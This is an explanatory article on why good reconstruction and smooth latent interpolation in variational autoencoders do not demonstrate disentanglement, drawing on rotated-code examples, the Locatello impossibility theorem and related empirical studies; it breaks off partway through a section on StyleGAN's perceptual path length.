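# Why good reconstruction and a smooth latent space do not show that a variational autoencoder is disentangled

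## What a variational autoencoder learns and what disentangled means

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a neural network that compresses an input, usually an image, into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the input from that list. Kingma and Welling (2013) introduced the model in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*. People train VAEs to generate new images, to repair damaged ones, and to get a compact description of their data for people or other programs to use. For that last purpose, it matters what each number stands for. If one number tracks an object's size and another tracks its position, a user can read the description directly, or change the size without changing anything else. Researchers call such a description disentangled. A VAE can rebuild its images well and blend smoothly from one to the next without learning a disentangled description.

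### The model and its loss

The list of numbers is the code, and each number in it is a latent variable, or latent. The first half of the model, the encoder, takes an image x and outputs a mean μⱼ and a standard deviation σⱼ for each latent j. These define a Gaussian distribution over plausible codes for that image. Its covariance matrix is diagonal, so the latents are uncorrelated given the image. This distribution is called the approximate posterior because it approximates the exact distribution of codes given the image, which is intractable when the rest of the model is a neural network.

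Next comes a sampling step. The model draws one code from the cloud by computing

zⱼ = μⱼ + σⱼ εⱼ,

where each εⱼ is fresh noise from a standard Gaussian. Writing the draw in this form keeps the randomness in ε, so gradients can flow back through μ and σ during training. Kingma and Welling found that a single draw per image was enough with batches of 100 images. The second half of the model, the decoder, turns the sampled code into a predicted image, or more exactly into a probability distribution over images. Once training is over, most users drop the noise and take the mean μ as the code.

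The last component is the prior, a fixed distribution that training pushes the latents towards. It is usually a standard Gaussian with independent coordinates. To make a new image, one draws a code from the prior and decodes it.

Training minimises the following quantity, averaged over the data:

loss = reconstruction error + β × KL term

The reconstruction error measures how far the decoder's output is from the input, usually pixel by pixel. For black-and-white images it is typically a cross-entropy, and for a Gaussian decoder of fixed variance it is equivalent to the squared difference between pixels. In the original model β equals 1, so minimising the loss maximises a lower bound on the log-probability the model assigns the data.

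The KL term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the approximate posterior from the prior: the average, over codes drawn from the cloud, of the cloud's log-density minus the prior's log-density. For Gaussians the average has a closed form. With a single latent, the cloud's log-density averages −½ log 2π − log σ − ½, and the prior's averages −½ log 2π − ½(μ² + σ²). Subtracting the second from the first, and adding up over latents, gives

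KL term = ½ Σⱼ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − 1 − log σⱼ²).

*KL Divergence Between Gaussians* (Muñoz and Ramele, 2026) works through the same calculation for the general case of Gaussians with arbitrary covariance matrices.

If a latent has μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image, it matches the prior exactly, so it carries no information about the image and adds nothing to the KL term of the loss. A latent that places an image at μ = 2 with σ = 0.1 adds about 3.8 nats (the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms). Training therefore favors precise codes far from the origin only where they reduce the reconstruction error by more than they increase the KL term. Neither term contains any information about size, position or any other property that a person would name.

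### Factors of variation

Factors of variation are properties that differ across the data and that a person would pick out, such as an object's shape, size or position. Comparing a code with these factors requires images with recorded factor values, which a handful of image sets provide.

The simplest dataset is *dSprites*, which Matthey, Higgins and colleagues (2017) generated with a computer program. Each image shows a white square, ellipse or heart on a 64 by 64 pixel grid. Each shape appears at six scales, forty rotations and 32 positions along each axis, and every combination occurs exactly once, which makes 737,280 images. Burgess and Kim (2018) built a three-dimensional counterpart, Shapes3D, on the same principle in *3D Shapes Dataset*. It has ten hues each for floor, wall and object, and eight sizes. The catalogue of the TensorFlow software library also lists four shapes and fifteen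 orientations, which makes 480,000 images.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) used both sets and three others in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, a study of more than 14,000 trained models. The other three were MPI3D (images of a robotic arm), Cars3D (rendered cars seen from different angles) and SmallNORB (photographs of toys under varying pose and lighting). In all five, the factor values determine the image completely. Locatello and colleagues describe uniformly distributed factors with a known generating process as a toy scenario. In dSprites, for example, large hearts are exactly as common as small ones, and few collections of real photographs are this evenly balanced.

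### Modular, compact, informative

A code can have three separate properties. It is modular if each latent carries information about at most one factor, compact if each factor is encoded in only one latent, and informative if the factors can be recovered from the code.

Different papers use different names for these properties, which causes a lot of confusion. *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations* (Eastwood and Williams, 2018) calls modularity "disentanglement" and compactness "completeness". *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings with the F-Statistic Loss* (Ridgeway and Mozer, 2018) calls informativeness "explicitness" and also requires that a simple mapping, such as a linear one, be enough to recover the factors.

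None of the properties is very useful alone. Zhang and Sugiyama (2023) give two extreme cases in *A Category-theoretical Meta-analysis of Definitions of Disentanglement*. An encoder that sends every image to the same point is perfectly modular, since no latent carries more than one factor, but it is useless because its output carries no information about the image. An encoder that rotates the factors loses no information but mixes them across its latents. They conclude that modularity and informativeness together should define disentanglement. They also prove that if a code has both properties and one component per factor, each factor can be read from its own component alone.

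Compactness is more contentious. Ridgeway and Mozer argue against requiring it, using the example of an object's orientation, an angle from 0 to 360 degrees. If the angle is stored as a single number, 359 degrees and 1 degree lie at opposite ends of the scale although the images are nearly identical. Storing it as a sine and a cosine puts them close together, but the factor then occupies two latents. Eastwood and Williams include compactness among their criteria, but accept that a model with a standard Gaussian prior cannot be expected to fit a circular factor into one latent. The extra latent also creates a problem. Zhang and Sugiyama point out that in redundant codes, some combinations of values correspond to no factor value. For example, no angle has a sine and a cosine that are both 1, so a decoder given those values may produce anything.

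Researchers most often call a code disentangled when each latent responds to one factor, and treat compactness as an optional further requirement. However, *Measuring Disentanglement* (Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues, 2020), a review of the scores that researchers use, found no unanimously accepted definition, and *L-VAE* (2025) notes that several are still in use.

### One pair of factors, two codes

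To illustrate the differences, suppose that images vary in just two independent factors, the size s₁ of an object and its horizontal position s₂, each measured on a scale where it follows a standard Gaussian. We can compare two ways of storing these factors in two latents, ignoring the encoder's noise for now.

Code A gives each factor its own latent: z₁ = s₁ and z₂ = s₂. Code B rotates the same plane by 45 degrees:

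z₁ = (s₁ − s₂)/√2 and z₂ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2.

| Image | Size s₁ | Position s₂ | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average size, centred | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Large, centred | 1 | 0 | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Average size, to the right | 0 | 1 | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
| Large, to the right | 1 | 1 | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |

Code B is as informative as code A, because rotating it back by 45 degrees recovers both factors without error. But it is neither modular nor compact, because half of each latent's variance comes from size and half from position. Raising z₁ by one unit while holding z₂ fixed makes the object 0.71 units larger and moves it 0.71 units to the left.

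The codes alone do not reveal the problem without the factor values. In code B the two latents are again standard Gaussians, and because they are jointly Gaussian and uncorrelated, they are independent. Plotted over the whole data set, the two codes form the same round cloud. Eastwood and Williams trace the difficulty to classical factor analysis, where if the data depend on a linear combination of factors whose joint distribution is spherically symmetric, one can recover those factors only up to a rotation. Independent Gaussian factors of equal variance are the standard case. *L-VAE* also assumes such factors when it gives its own definition of disentanglement, so the example is not especially contrived.

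Whether code B counts as entangled depends on the definition. *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018) starts from transformations of the world, such as moving an object or changing its colour. Under its definition, a representation is disentangled if it splits into independent subspaces, each of which changes with one kind of transformation and is unaffected by the rest. A subspace may have several dimensions and any basis. In the paper's example of an object on a grid, the axes for horizontal and vertical position can be rotated to any angle relative to the grid. Read literally, this definition counts code B as disentangled, because a change of size moves the code along one diagonal of the plane, a change of position moves it along the other, and each diagonal is a subspace, even though neither lines up with a latent. That may be enough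 for some uses, but not for adjusting one latent and seeing only the size change, which is the use the usual definition is meant for.

### Why people expected VAEs to disentangle

The idea that a VAE might find the right axes without labels comes mostly from Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*. They wanted to reconstruct the data as well as possible while keeping the KL term below a fixed limit. Turning that limit into a penalty weighted by β gives the loss above, and they proposed setting β above 1.

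Higgins and colleagues hypothesised that a heavier penalty would encourage disentangling. The prior has independent coordinates, so a stronger pull towards it should favour independent latents. A heavier penalty also reduces how much information about the image the code can hold, which should lead the model to the most efficient code it can find. If independent factors produced the data, the most efficient code should keep them separate. This last step is the weakest. Code B matches the prior as well as code A does, so the independence of the prior's coordinates gives no reason to prefer one to the other. Higgins and colleagues themselves wrote that a representation with independent latents is not necessarily disentangled.

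People were persuaded largely by pictures of latent traversals, which are made by decoding a series of codes in which one latent varies and the others stay fixed. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, a model with β = 250 had a latent that turned the face from side to side. In the ordinary VAE, with β = 1, turning the face also changed the expression, the apparent gender and the presence of glasses. On images of chairs, a model with β = 5 separated the width of the chair from the style of its legs, which the ordinary VAE mixed.

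On dSprites, where the factors are known, a model with β = 4 used one latent for each position coordinate, one for scale and two for rotation. The rotation pair resembled a sine and a cosine, much as one would expect from the argument about angles. In the ordinary VAE, every latent but one mixed at least two factors. Higgins and colleagues also devised a score that measures how accurately a simple classifier can identify, from the codes, which factor the experimenters held fixed. The model with β = 4 scored 99.2%, and the ordinary VAE scored 61.6%.

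These impressive results describe only the better half of the outcomes. For each kind of model, the team trained ten copies from different random starting points, scored each copy three times, and discarded the lower half of the thirty scores to exclude runs that had failed to converge. A person with one trained model does not know which half it belongs to. The team also noted that alignment between latents and intuitive factors was very common in their experiments but not guaranteed.

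A convincing traversal also makes it easy to confuse three claims about a model. The first is that the code keeps enough information for the decoded face to be recognisable as the original. The second is that the decoder varies smoothly, so that a small step in the code makes a small change in the picture. The third is that the axes match the factors, so that moving one latent turns the head and does nothing else. Codes A and B differ only on the third. A decoder for code B can rotate its input back by 45 degrees and pass the result to the decoder for code A. It then produces the same image for every combination of size and position. Since a rotation preserves distances, equally long steps through the two codes can produce exactly the same gradual changes.

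## What the reconstruction error can and cannot tell you

Code B's decoder only has to undo a rotation, and the same trick works for any change of code that loses no information. Take a trained encoder and decoder, and let r be any invertible function of the latents, such as a rotation, a stretch or a nonlinear warp. Now build a second model whose encoder outputs r(z) wherever the first one output z, and whose decoder applies the inverse r⁻¹ before anything else. For every image x,

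Dec′(Enc′(x)) = Dec(r⁻¹(r(Enc(x)))) = Dec(Enc(x)).

The two models produce identical outputs, so their reconstruction errors are identical too, under squared differences, cross-entropy or any other comparison of output with input. This holds even with the encoder's noise, as long as r acts on the code after sampling.

For a rotation, the second model is no more complicated than the first. The encoder usually computes its means with a linear layer, and the decoder usually begins with one. Multiplying the encoder layer's weights by the rotation and the decoder layer's weights by the inverse rotation gives the second model without changing the architecture.

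### The same error at every angle

The squared correlations between latents and factors show how much codes A and B differ. Each one is the share of a latent's variance that a straight-line prediction from a factor accounts for. In code B, each factor contributes half of each latent's variance, so all four squared correlations are 0.5.

| Latent | Squared correlation with size | Squared correlation with position |
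|---|---|---|
| Code A, z₁ | 1 | 0 |
| Code A, z₂ | 0 | 1 |
| Code B, z₁ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Code B, z₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A rotation by another angle θ replaces the halves with cos²θ and sin²θ. At 10 degrees these are 0.97 and 0.03, which most people would accept as disentangled. The reconstruction error is identical at 0, 10 and 45 degrees.

The KL term can be the same for both codes too. The large, centred object has means (1, 0) in code A and (0.71, 0.71) in code B, and the squares of the means add up to 1 in each. If the encoder uses σ = 0.1 for both latents, the KL term is 4.1 nats in either code. The two codes then have the same total training loss at any β.

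Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, state the general result as two propositions. They compare a model with a copy that applies a rotation U to the encoder's output and undoes the rotation in the decoder. They assume a rotationally symmetric prior, such as a standard Gaussian, whose density depends only on the distance from the origin.

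Rotating a VAE's codes by U, and having the decoder undo the rotation, does not change the log-probability the model assigns to the data. That probability is the decoder's probability for an image averaged over all codes drawn from the prior, and a rotation only swaps codes that are equally likely under the prior. The evidence lower bound, which a VAE with β = 1 maximises, is also unchanged. Its reconstruction term stays the same because the decoder undoes the rotation. Its KL term stays the same because rotating two distributions together does not alter their divergence, and the rotated prior is the same prior.

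The bound in this proposition is idealised. A real encoder with a diagonal covariance matrix cannot output every rotated cloud, which breaks the symmetry whenever the latents have unequal σ. Still, Rolínek and colleagues conclude that likelihood-based methods with such priors "cannot claim to be designed to produce disentangled representations". In their example, a code stores the direction of a face, its skin brightness and its hair length in separate latents. A rotation in three dimensions can replace the first latent with 0.75 of the direction plus 0.25 of the brightness plus 0.61 of the hair length. The faces come out exactly as before, but no latent has a meaning a person could name.

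### The impossibility theorem

A prior that is not round can reveal some rotations. For example, if size and position are uniform between 0 and 1, the codes fill a square, and rotating them by 45 degrees gives a diamond, which is visible in a plot of the codes.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this does not help. Let z have at least two coordinates and a density that factorises, p(z) = p(z₁)p(z₂)…p(z_d), so that the coordinates are independent. Then there are infinitely many invertible functions f, from the range of z to itself, with two properties:

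- f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z.
- Almost everywhere, every coordinate of f(z) changes when any single coordinate of z changes.

The proof constructs f by passing through a Gaussian:

1. Replace each coordinate by its cumulative probability, the chance that the coordinate falls at or below that value. The results are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Turn each uniform value into a standard Gaussian one with the inverse of the Gaussian's cumulative distribution function.
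3. Multiply by an orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection) that has no zero entries. This mixes all the coordinates and leaves the distribution standard Gaussian.
4. Undo step 2 and then step 1.

With two uniform factors and the rotation from code B, an object of size 0.8 at position 0.5 becomes (0.84, 0) after step 2 and (0.60, 0.60) after the rotation, and its final code is (0.72, 0.72). If the object moves to position 0.8 and its size stays the same, the Gaussian values are (0.84, 0.84), the rotation gives (0, 1.19), and the final code is (0.50, 0.88). Both latents changed even though only the position did. Over the whole data set, the new codes fill the same square as evenly as the old ones, so a plot of the codes would not show the difference.

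The shape of the prior enters only in steps 1 and 4, and cumulative probabilities turn any variable with a density into a uniform one, so the theorem covers uniform, Laplace and lopsided priors as well as Gaussian ones. The theorem as stated does not apply to a factor like object shape, which has only three possible values and so has no density. On a perfectly balanced grid like dSprites, however, any reshuffling of the factor combinations also preserves their distribution. Locatello and colleagues proved the result only for independent coordinates but expected it to hold more widely, and *On Implicit Regularization in β-VAEs* (2020) extends it to correlated priors.

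Suppose that a method has found a code that is perfectly disentangled with respect to z. A second generating process, with latents f(z) and a decoder that first applies the inverse of f, produces the same images with the same frequencies. With respect to f(z), the same code is completely entangled. Images alone cannot distinguish the two processes, so a method that learns only from images must fail for at least one of them. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) notes that the result holds even with infinite data.

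In the running example, one process samples a size and a position and renders the object. The other samples two blends of size and position and renders the same object from those. People find the first description natural and the second contrived, but nothing in the distribution of the images favors either one.

### An older result about mixed signals

Statisticians already knew of a similar problem from independent component analysis (ICA), which tries to recover independent source signals from recordings that mix them. This can be done if the mixing is linear and the sources are not Gaussian. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) review the theory in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* and trace the failure in the Gaussian case to the rotation problem of classical factor analysis. They add that popular deep generative models tend to start from uncorrelated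 Gaussian latents of equal variance and so have the same problem.

When the mixing is nonlinear, knowing that the sources are independent and non-Gaussian is not enough to identify them. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed this in *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (1999). In his annotated list of *Publications*, Hyvärinen summarises the paper as showing that the solution is highly non-unique if the data have no temporal structure. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) describes the construction behind this result. For any two random variables x₁ and x₂, there is a function g(x₁, x₂) that is independent of x₁. One such function is the cumulative probability of x₂ given x₁, which for continuous variables is uniform whatever the value of x₁. Independence alone therefore cannot distinguish the real sources from the pair x₁ and g, even if x₁ is just the brightness of one pixel.

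Locatello and colleagues acknowledge the overlap with the older result. They see their main novelty as explicitly constructing two latent spaces that are completely entangled with each other, which connects that result to the usual notion of disentanglement.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem concerns arbitrary generative models. It shows that an entangled alternative with the same distribution always exists, but not that training is equally likely to find it. Real images do not come from arbitrary processes, and networks learn some functions more easily than others. Locatello and colleagues say that disentangling without labels may still work in practice, but the theorem rules out doing it without assumptions. They argue that it requires assumptions about both the model, so that training favours certain solutions, and the data, so that those solutions match the true factors.

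Some assumptions remove part of the ambiguity. *Identifiability of latent variable models with flexible latent distributions* (2026) studies simple decoders for binary data, in which the probability of each pixel depends on a weighted sum of the latents. Under regularity conditions, and as the number of pixels grows, the data determine the decoder up to a rotation, even if the prior is learned too. This rules out the nonlinear warps but does not settle the choice between codes A and B.

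Restricting how the factors change the image can rule out more codes. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) assumes that different factors change the image in orthogonal directions. This means that if each pixel's change from a small step in one factor is multiplied by its change from a small step in another, the products sum to zero. Size and position satisfy this for a symmetric object on a plain background. Growing brightens the left and right edges equally, whereas moving brightens one edge and darkens the other, so the products cancel. In code B, the sum is half the difference between the squared effects of size and position, so it is zero only if the two factors change the pixels by equal amounts.

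Under this assumption and a further technical condition, Simon and colleagues prove that independent factors are identifiable if at most one of them is Gaussian. They also prove identifiability for dependent factors if the factors are bounded and every combination of values can occur. Neither result covers two Gaussian factors, as in codes A and B.

Their experiments also show that a model can fit the data well without recovering the factors. They trained 720 normalizing flows, which are invertible networks that learn the distribution of the data, on synthetic data with known factors. All the models fitted the data about equally well, but the ones without the orthogonality constraint consistently failed to recover the factors, while those with it often came close to perfect recovery. The synthetic data satisfied the assumption by construction, but photographs may not.

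Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026), in *DSReg*, train encoders without a decoder and assume instead that different factors affect different sets of observed variables. They note that no criterion based only on the distribution of Gaussian latents can detect a rotation, so they look at which observed variables each latent affects. A rotated latent that mixes two factors affects the pixels of both, so searching for the sparsest pattern undoes the rotation. This does not help if the factors affect the same pixels, for example if size and position can each alter every pixel in the image. Matthes, Han and Shen (2025), in *Mechanistic Independence*, develop a family of such conditions, all of which define factors by how they act on the observations instead of by their distribution.

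Extra information can also help identify the factors. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019) attributes the failure to priors that do not depend on any observed variable. Hyvärinen and colleagues review proofs that, under technical conditions, the factors become identifiable when the data form a time series or come with a suitable additional variable, such as the index of the subject in a medical study. None of these remedies relies on the reconstruction error, which is the same for every code that the decoder can invert.

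### What a low error does show

A low error is still worth having because, as Rolínek and colleagues note, disentanglement is impossible without a code expressive enough for good reconstruction. If the code has lost an object's position, for example, no latent can represent it.

If two images get the same code, the decoder returns the same output for both. The midpoint between the images minimizes the average of the two squared errors, so that average is at least a quarter of the squared distance between the images. If the actual average for the pair is smaller, the code must distinguish them.

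Suppose each image shows a white square of 16 by 16 pixels on a black background of 64 by 64, with pixel values of 0 and 1. Two squares that do not overlap differ in 512 pixels, so giving them the same code produces a squared error of at least 128 per image, or 0.031 per pixel. Squares offset by one pixel differ in 32 pixels, and giving them the same code produces an error of at least 8 per image. If some images also contain a mark of four pixels, a code that omits the mark need add no more than 1 to the error per image, or 0.00024 per pixel.

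Pixel error weighs each factor by how many pixels it changes and by how much, even when the most important thing in the picture is a small mark, such as a lesion in a scan. *Discriminative Regularization for Generative Models* (2016) similarly criticizes the Gaussian decoder because nothing in it pushes the model to capture the features that matter to human perception. A low average error therefore shows that the code has kept the factors with large effects on the pixels, but finding out whether it has kept a factor with a small effect requires a separate test.

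A high reconstruction error can mean that the model has dropped one or more small but meaningful factors, or that the images contain detail that no short code could hold. Locatello and colleagues included a version of dSprites with random noise in the background. A code that recorded shape, size, rotation and position exactly would still leave all of that noise as error. An image of the difference between input and output is more useful than the average error for telling these causes apart. Evenly spread speckle suggests noise, whereas an error that keeps appearing at the same part of the object suggests a lost factor.

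### Two recent uses of the Stable Diffusion VAE

Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, contains a VAE that compresses pictures before the generator works on them. Researchers now reuse this VAE on medical and biological images, and the natural first check is how well it reconstructs them.

*SD-FSMIS* (2026), which adapts Stable Diffusion to outline organs in scans from a few examples, reports a mean squared error of 0.0005 on abdominal MRI images and 0.0020 on CT images. The paper takes these low values as confirmation that the latent space captures the essential structural and textural features of the anatomy. It is reasonable to infer that the latent space keeps information about large structures, which most organs are. But "essential" is too strong, because a reconstruction of the small black-and-white image above could omit two four-pixel marks entirely with an error of only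 0.0005 per pixel. The paper does not claim that individual latents correspond to anatomical features, and these errors would not support that claim.

In *Compressing Biology*, Cropsal and Mercado (2025) passed microscope images of stained cells, treated with 307 compounds or control conditions, through the same VAE. The pixel error was lower than for natural photographs, but they point out that it does not measure whether the relevant biology survives. So they also measured the fraction of treatments distinguishable from untreated controls, using features from a separate image-recognition network. For one cell line, this fraction went from 0.873 on the originals to 0.906 on the reconstructions after 24 hours of treatment, and from 0.961 to 0.951 after 48 hours. The small increase at 24 hours may come from the removal of noise, and they warn that their use of controls in processing may have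 leaked information.

This is good evidence that the code keeps what is needed to detect a treatment. It is not evidence of disentanglement, and Cropsal and Mercado do not claim it is. They chose not to examine the latent space beyond measuring how far the codes depart from a standard Gaussian. Their study is therefore a current example of properly testing what information a code keeps, without treating the result as proof of separated factors.

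### Sharp digits with mixed axes

*Disentangling Variational Autoencoders* (Pastrana, 2022) compares reconstruction and disentanglement in a small experiment. Pastrana trained three kinds of model, each with ten latents, on MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits. The first was an ordinary VAE, the second was a β-VAE with β = 10, and the third also had β = 10 but received the digit's label as an extra input to its encoder and decoder. Pastrana then encoded a digit and ran a latent traversal from −5 to 5 on each latent.

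The ordinary VAE gave the sharpest digits, but none of its latents corresponded to a single visual property. With β = 10 and no labels, the digits were blurrier and four latents had no visible effect, but the others still mixed properties. Moving one of them turned an 8 into a 6 at one end of the range and into a 3 at the other. Only the model with labels clearly separated any properties. Seven of its latents did nothing, and the other three controlled line weight, tilt and width consistently across the digits.

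Someone choosing among these models by sharpness would have picked one with mixed axes. This does not show that sharp output causes mixing or that blur prevents it. The blurrier model without labels was not clearly disentangled either, and adding labels improved the training objective by about 15% at the same β. In a much larger study, Locatello and colleagues found no clear relationship between unsupervised measures such as reconstruction error and disentanglement scores. Pastrana's evidence is limited because it covers one data set and Pastrana judged the alignment by eye from the traversals, without a numerical score.

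## What smooth interpolations and latent traversals show

People who train VAEs also judge them by interpolation. They encode two images, decode points on a path between the two latent vectors, and look at the frames. In a good model, one face turns gradually into another, and every frame in between is a plausible face. Straight-line interpolation gives exactly the same frames in codes A and B, so a smooth transition doesn't show that the model has separated the factors in the data.

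### The same frames from both codes

The point a fraction t of the way from code a to code b is (1 − t)a + tb. Let R be the 45-degree rotation that turns code A into code B. Because R is linear,

R((1 − t)a + tb) = (1 − t)Ra + tRb.

In words, rotating a point on code A's path gives the matching point on code B's path. Code B's decoder starts by undoing the rotation, so it ends up decoding the same point as code A's decoder. Here is the path from a large, centred object to an object of average size on the right:

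| Fraction t | Code A | Code B | Decoded size | Decoded position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | 1 | 0 |
| 0.25 | (0.75, 0.25) | (0.35, 0.71) | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0.71) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | (0.25, 0.75) | (−0.35, 0.71) | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 1 | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) | 0 | 1 |

Both factors change in these frames because the two end images differ in both. If the end images differed only in size, only the size would change, in both codes. So even an interpolation that changes a single property is not evidence that a single latent controls it.

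Some people prefer curved paths. A code drawn from a standard Gaussian with 100 latents lies about 10 units from the origin, but the midpoint of two such codes lies only about 7 units out, where the prior puts almost no codes. *Semantic Interpolation in Implicit Models* (2017) describes the effect in a generative adversarial network (GAN), an image generator that learns by trying to fool a second network. With a Gaussian prior, straight paths passed through regions the generator had never seen in training, and the images there were garbage. Spherical interpolation avoids this by following an arc. *Review of Disentanglement Approaches for Medical Applications* (2022) gives the formula, in which θ is the angle between the two codes:

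[sin((1 − t)θ) a + sin(tθ) b] / sin θ.

A rotation does not change the angle between two codes, so both weights stay the same and the frames are again identical. The result for straight paths holds more generally, for any invertible linear map, including stretches that change the angle.

A nonlinear warp bends the path, though sometimes only slightly. The warp in the impossibility theorem gave an object of size 0.8 the code (0.72, 0.72) at position 0.5 and (0.50, 0.88) at position 0.8. Halfway between these codes, the decoder draws an object of size 0.79 at position 0.66, compared with size 0.80 at position 0.65 for an unwarped code. Few people would notice the difference, even though each latent mixes size and position.

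### Where the smoothness comes from

The usual layers of a decoder are continuous functions, so a small enough step in the code makes a small change in the image. A continuous decoder can still be very steep. In a VAE, the noise added to the code is mostly what flattens the decoder, because during training it has to produce the same image from any code sampled for that image. Ghosh, Sajjadi and colleagues (2019) point out in *From Variational to Deterministic Autoencoders* that a Gaussian VAE therefore amounts to an ordinary autoencoder with noise added to the decoder's input.

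For squared error, small σ and good reconstructions, the noise adds roughly

Σⱼ σⱼ² gⱼ²

to the reconstruction error, where gⱼ is the rate at which the image changes with latent j, measured as a distance in pixel space. Training can reduce this cost by making the decoder less steep. Suppose that σ is 0.1 for both latents, and that the image changes at a rate of 10 per unit of size and 4 per unit of position. In code A the cost is 0.01 × (100 + 16) = 1.16. Rotating the code redistributes the squared rates between the latents, but they still add up to 116, so the cost in code B is also 1.16. As long as the noise is equal in all directions, it smooths both codes equally.

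The clouds of two images can also overlap. The decoder then sometimes receives a code that could have come from either image, and the output that minimises squared error is a weighted average of the two. This adds little error if the images are nearly the same, so training tends to put similar images next to each other. A larger β widens the clouds and increases the overlap.

"Similar" here means similar in pixels. For the white square of 16 by 16 pixels, confusing two distant positions gets 16 times as many pixels wrong as confusing neighbouring ones, but for a square of 2 by 2 pixels it gets only twice as many wrong. Watters, Matthey and colleagues (2019) give this explanation in *Spatial Broadcast Decoder* for why standard VAEs often learned codes that were discontinuous in position, and did so more often when the objects were smaller. A VAE can thus fail to be smooth in a factor even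 though its decoder is a continuous function.

Ghosh and colleagues also showed that smoothness does not require a KL term. Their regularised autoencoders use no noise and no fixed prior. Their loss combines the reconstruction error, a penalty on the squared length of the code, and a penalty that keeps the decoder from becoming too steep, such as the sum of its squared weights. To test interpolation, they decoded the midpoints between random pairs of test images and computed the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images in the features of a recognition network and is lower when they match more closely.

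| Model | MNIST digits | CIFAR-10 photographs | CelebA faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 18.21 | 88.62 | 44.49 |
| Regularised autoencoder, squared weights | 14.54 | 62.54 | 45.98 |
| Plain autoencoder | 17.12 | 61.57 | 50.94 |

The autoencoder with the weight penalty did better than the VAE on two of the three data sets and came close on the third. Even the plain autoencoder, trained only on reconstruction error, did better than the VAE on two. The FID of midpoints measures whether they look real but not whether the change is gradual, and some of the gap on CIFAR-10 probably reflects the VAE's poorer reconstructions. But the transitions of the regularised models also looked smoother to Ghosh and colleagues than those of the competing models.

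Like the noise, the penalties in these models do not distinguish code A from code B. Rotating the code does not change its length. It also leaves the sum of the decoder's squared weights unchanged, since the inverse rotation can go into the first layer. The other two penalties tested, on the decoder's gradient and on the largest singular value of each layer, are also unchanged.

### The case for smoothness

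In *Understanding and Improving Interpolation in Autoencoders via an Adversarial Regularizer*, Berthelot, Raffel and colleagues (2018) argue that good interpolation still shows that an autoencoder has not just memorised how to rebuild a small set of images. To measure interpolation quality, they used images of a single 16-pixel line running from the centre at some angle. A perfect interpolation turns the line from one angle to the other at an even pace by the shortest route.

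The paper scores interpolations on two measures. The distance from real lines is the average cosine distance between each frame and the most similar true line image. The unevenness is the largest single jump in angle, as a share of the whole turn, minus the share that an even pace would give. Both are zero for a perfect interpolation. The paper also proposes a training method, ACAI, which trains a critic network to predict how far along the path a frame lies and trains the autoencoder to make those predictions wrong.

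They then tested whether better interpolation goes with more useful codes by training a single-layer classifier, on several image sets, to predict an image's class from its code. The table lists the interpolation scores on the line images next to the classifier's accuracy with 256 latents on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

| Model | Distance from real lines (× 1,000) | Unevenness | Accuracy on SVHN |
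|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 6.88 | 0.44 | 22.7% |
| Denoising autoencoder | 4.21 | 0.66 | 77.9% |
| VAE | 1.21 | 0.49 | 66.3% |
| Adversarial autoencoder | 3.26 | 0.14 | 22.8% |
| ACAI | 0.24 | 0.10 | 85.1% |

ACAI was the best on all three measures, which supports the link Berthelot and colleagues suggest. The other models' results support it less. The adversarial autoencoder, which uses a critic instead of a KL term to match its codes to the prior, turned the lines almost as evenly as ACAI, but classification from its codes was no more accurate than from raw pixels (23.5%). The denoising autoencoder, which learns to rebuild clean images from noisy ones, interpolated badly but came second in classification accuracy. The VAE's frames looked realistic, but the lines often jumped between angles or turned the long way round.

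None of this tests whether latents match factors. The lines have only one factor, so there is no other factor to mix it with. The classifier takes a weighted sum of all the latents, so rotating the code and the weights in the same way leaves its predictions unchanged, and codes A and B would do equally well. The experiment tests whether a linear classifier can find the class, although Berthelot and colleagues describe it as a test of whether the code has disentangled factors such as class identity.

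Karras, Laine and Aila (2018), in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, made smoothness into an explicit measure of disentanglement. They had noticed that features absent from both end images could appear halfway along an interpolation, which they took as a sign of entanglement. Their measure, perceptual path length, works as follows:

1. Draw two random codes and a random point t on the path between them.
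2. Decode the points at t and t + ε, with ε = 0.0001.
3. Compare the two images with a distance that uses the features of a recognition network and that its designers fitted to human judgements of similarity.
4. Divide by ε², and average over 100,000 such draws.

On photographs of faces, a traditional GAN had a path length of 412.0. The new generator, which first maps its random input to an intermediate code, had a path length of 200.5 in that code. Karras and colleagues also measured separability, or how well a flat boundary in the code separates faces with and without each of 40 attributes. Lower is better on both measures. The traditional GAN scored 10.78 on separability and the new generator scored 3.54. Before the team added noise inputs to the new generator's layers, its path length was 446.2, worse than the traditional GAN's, but its separability was already 3.61. Adding the noise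 inputs cut the path length by more than half and hardly changed the separability.

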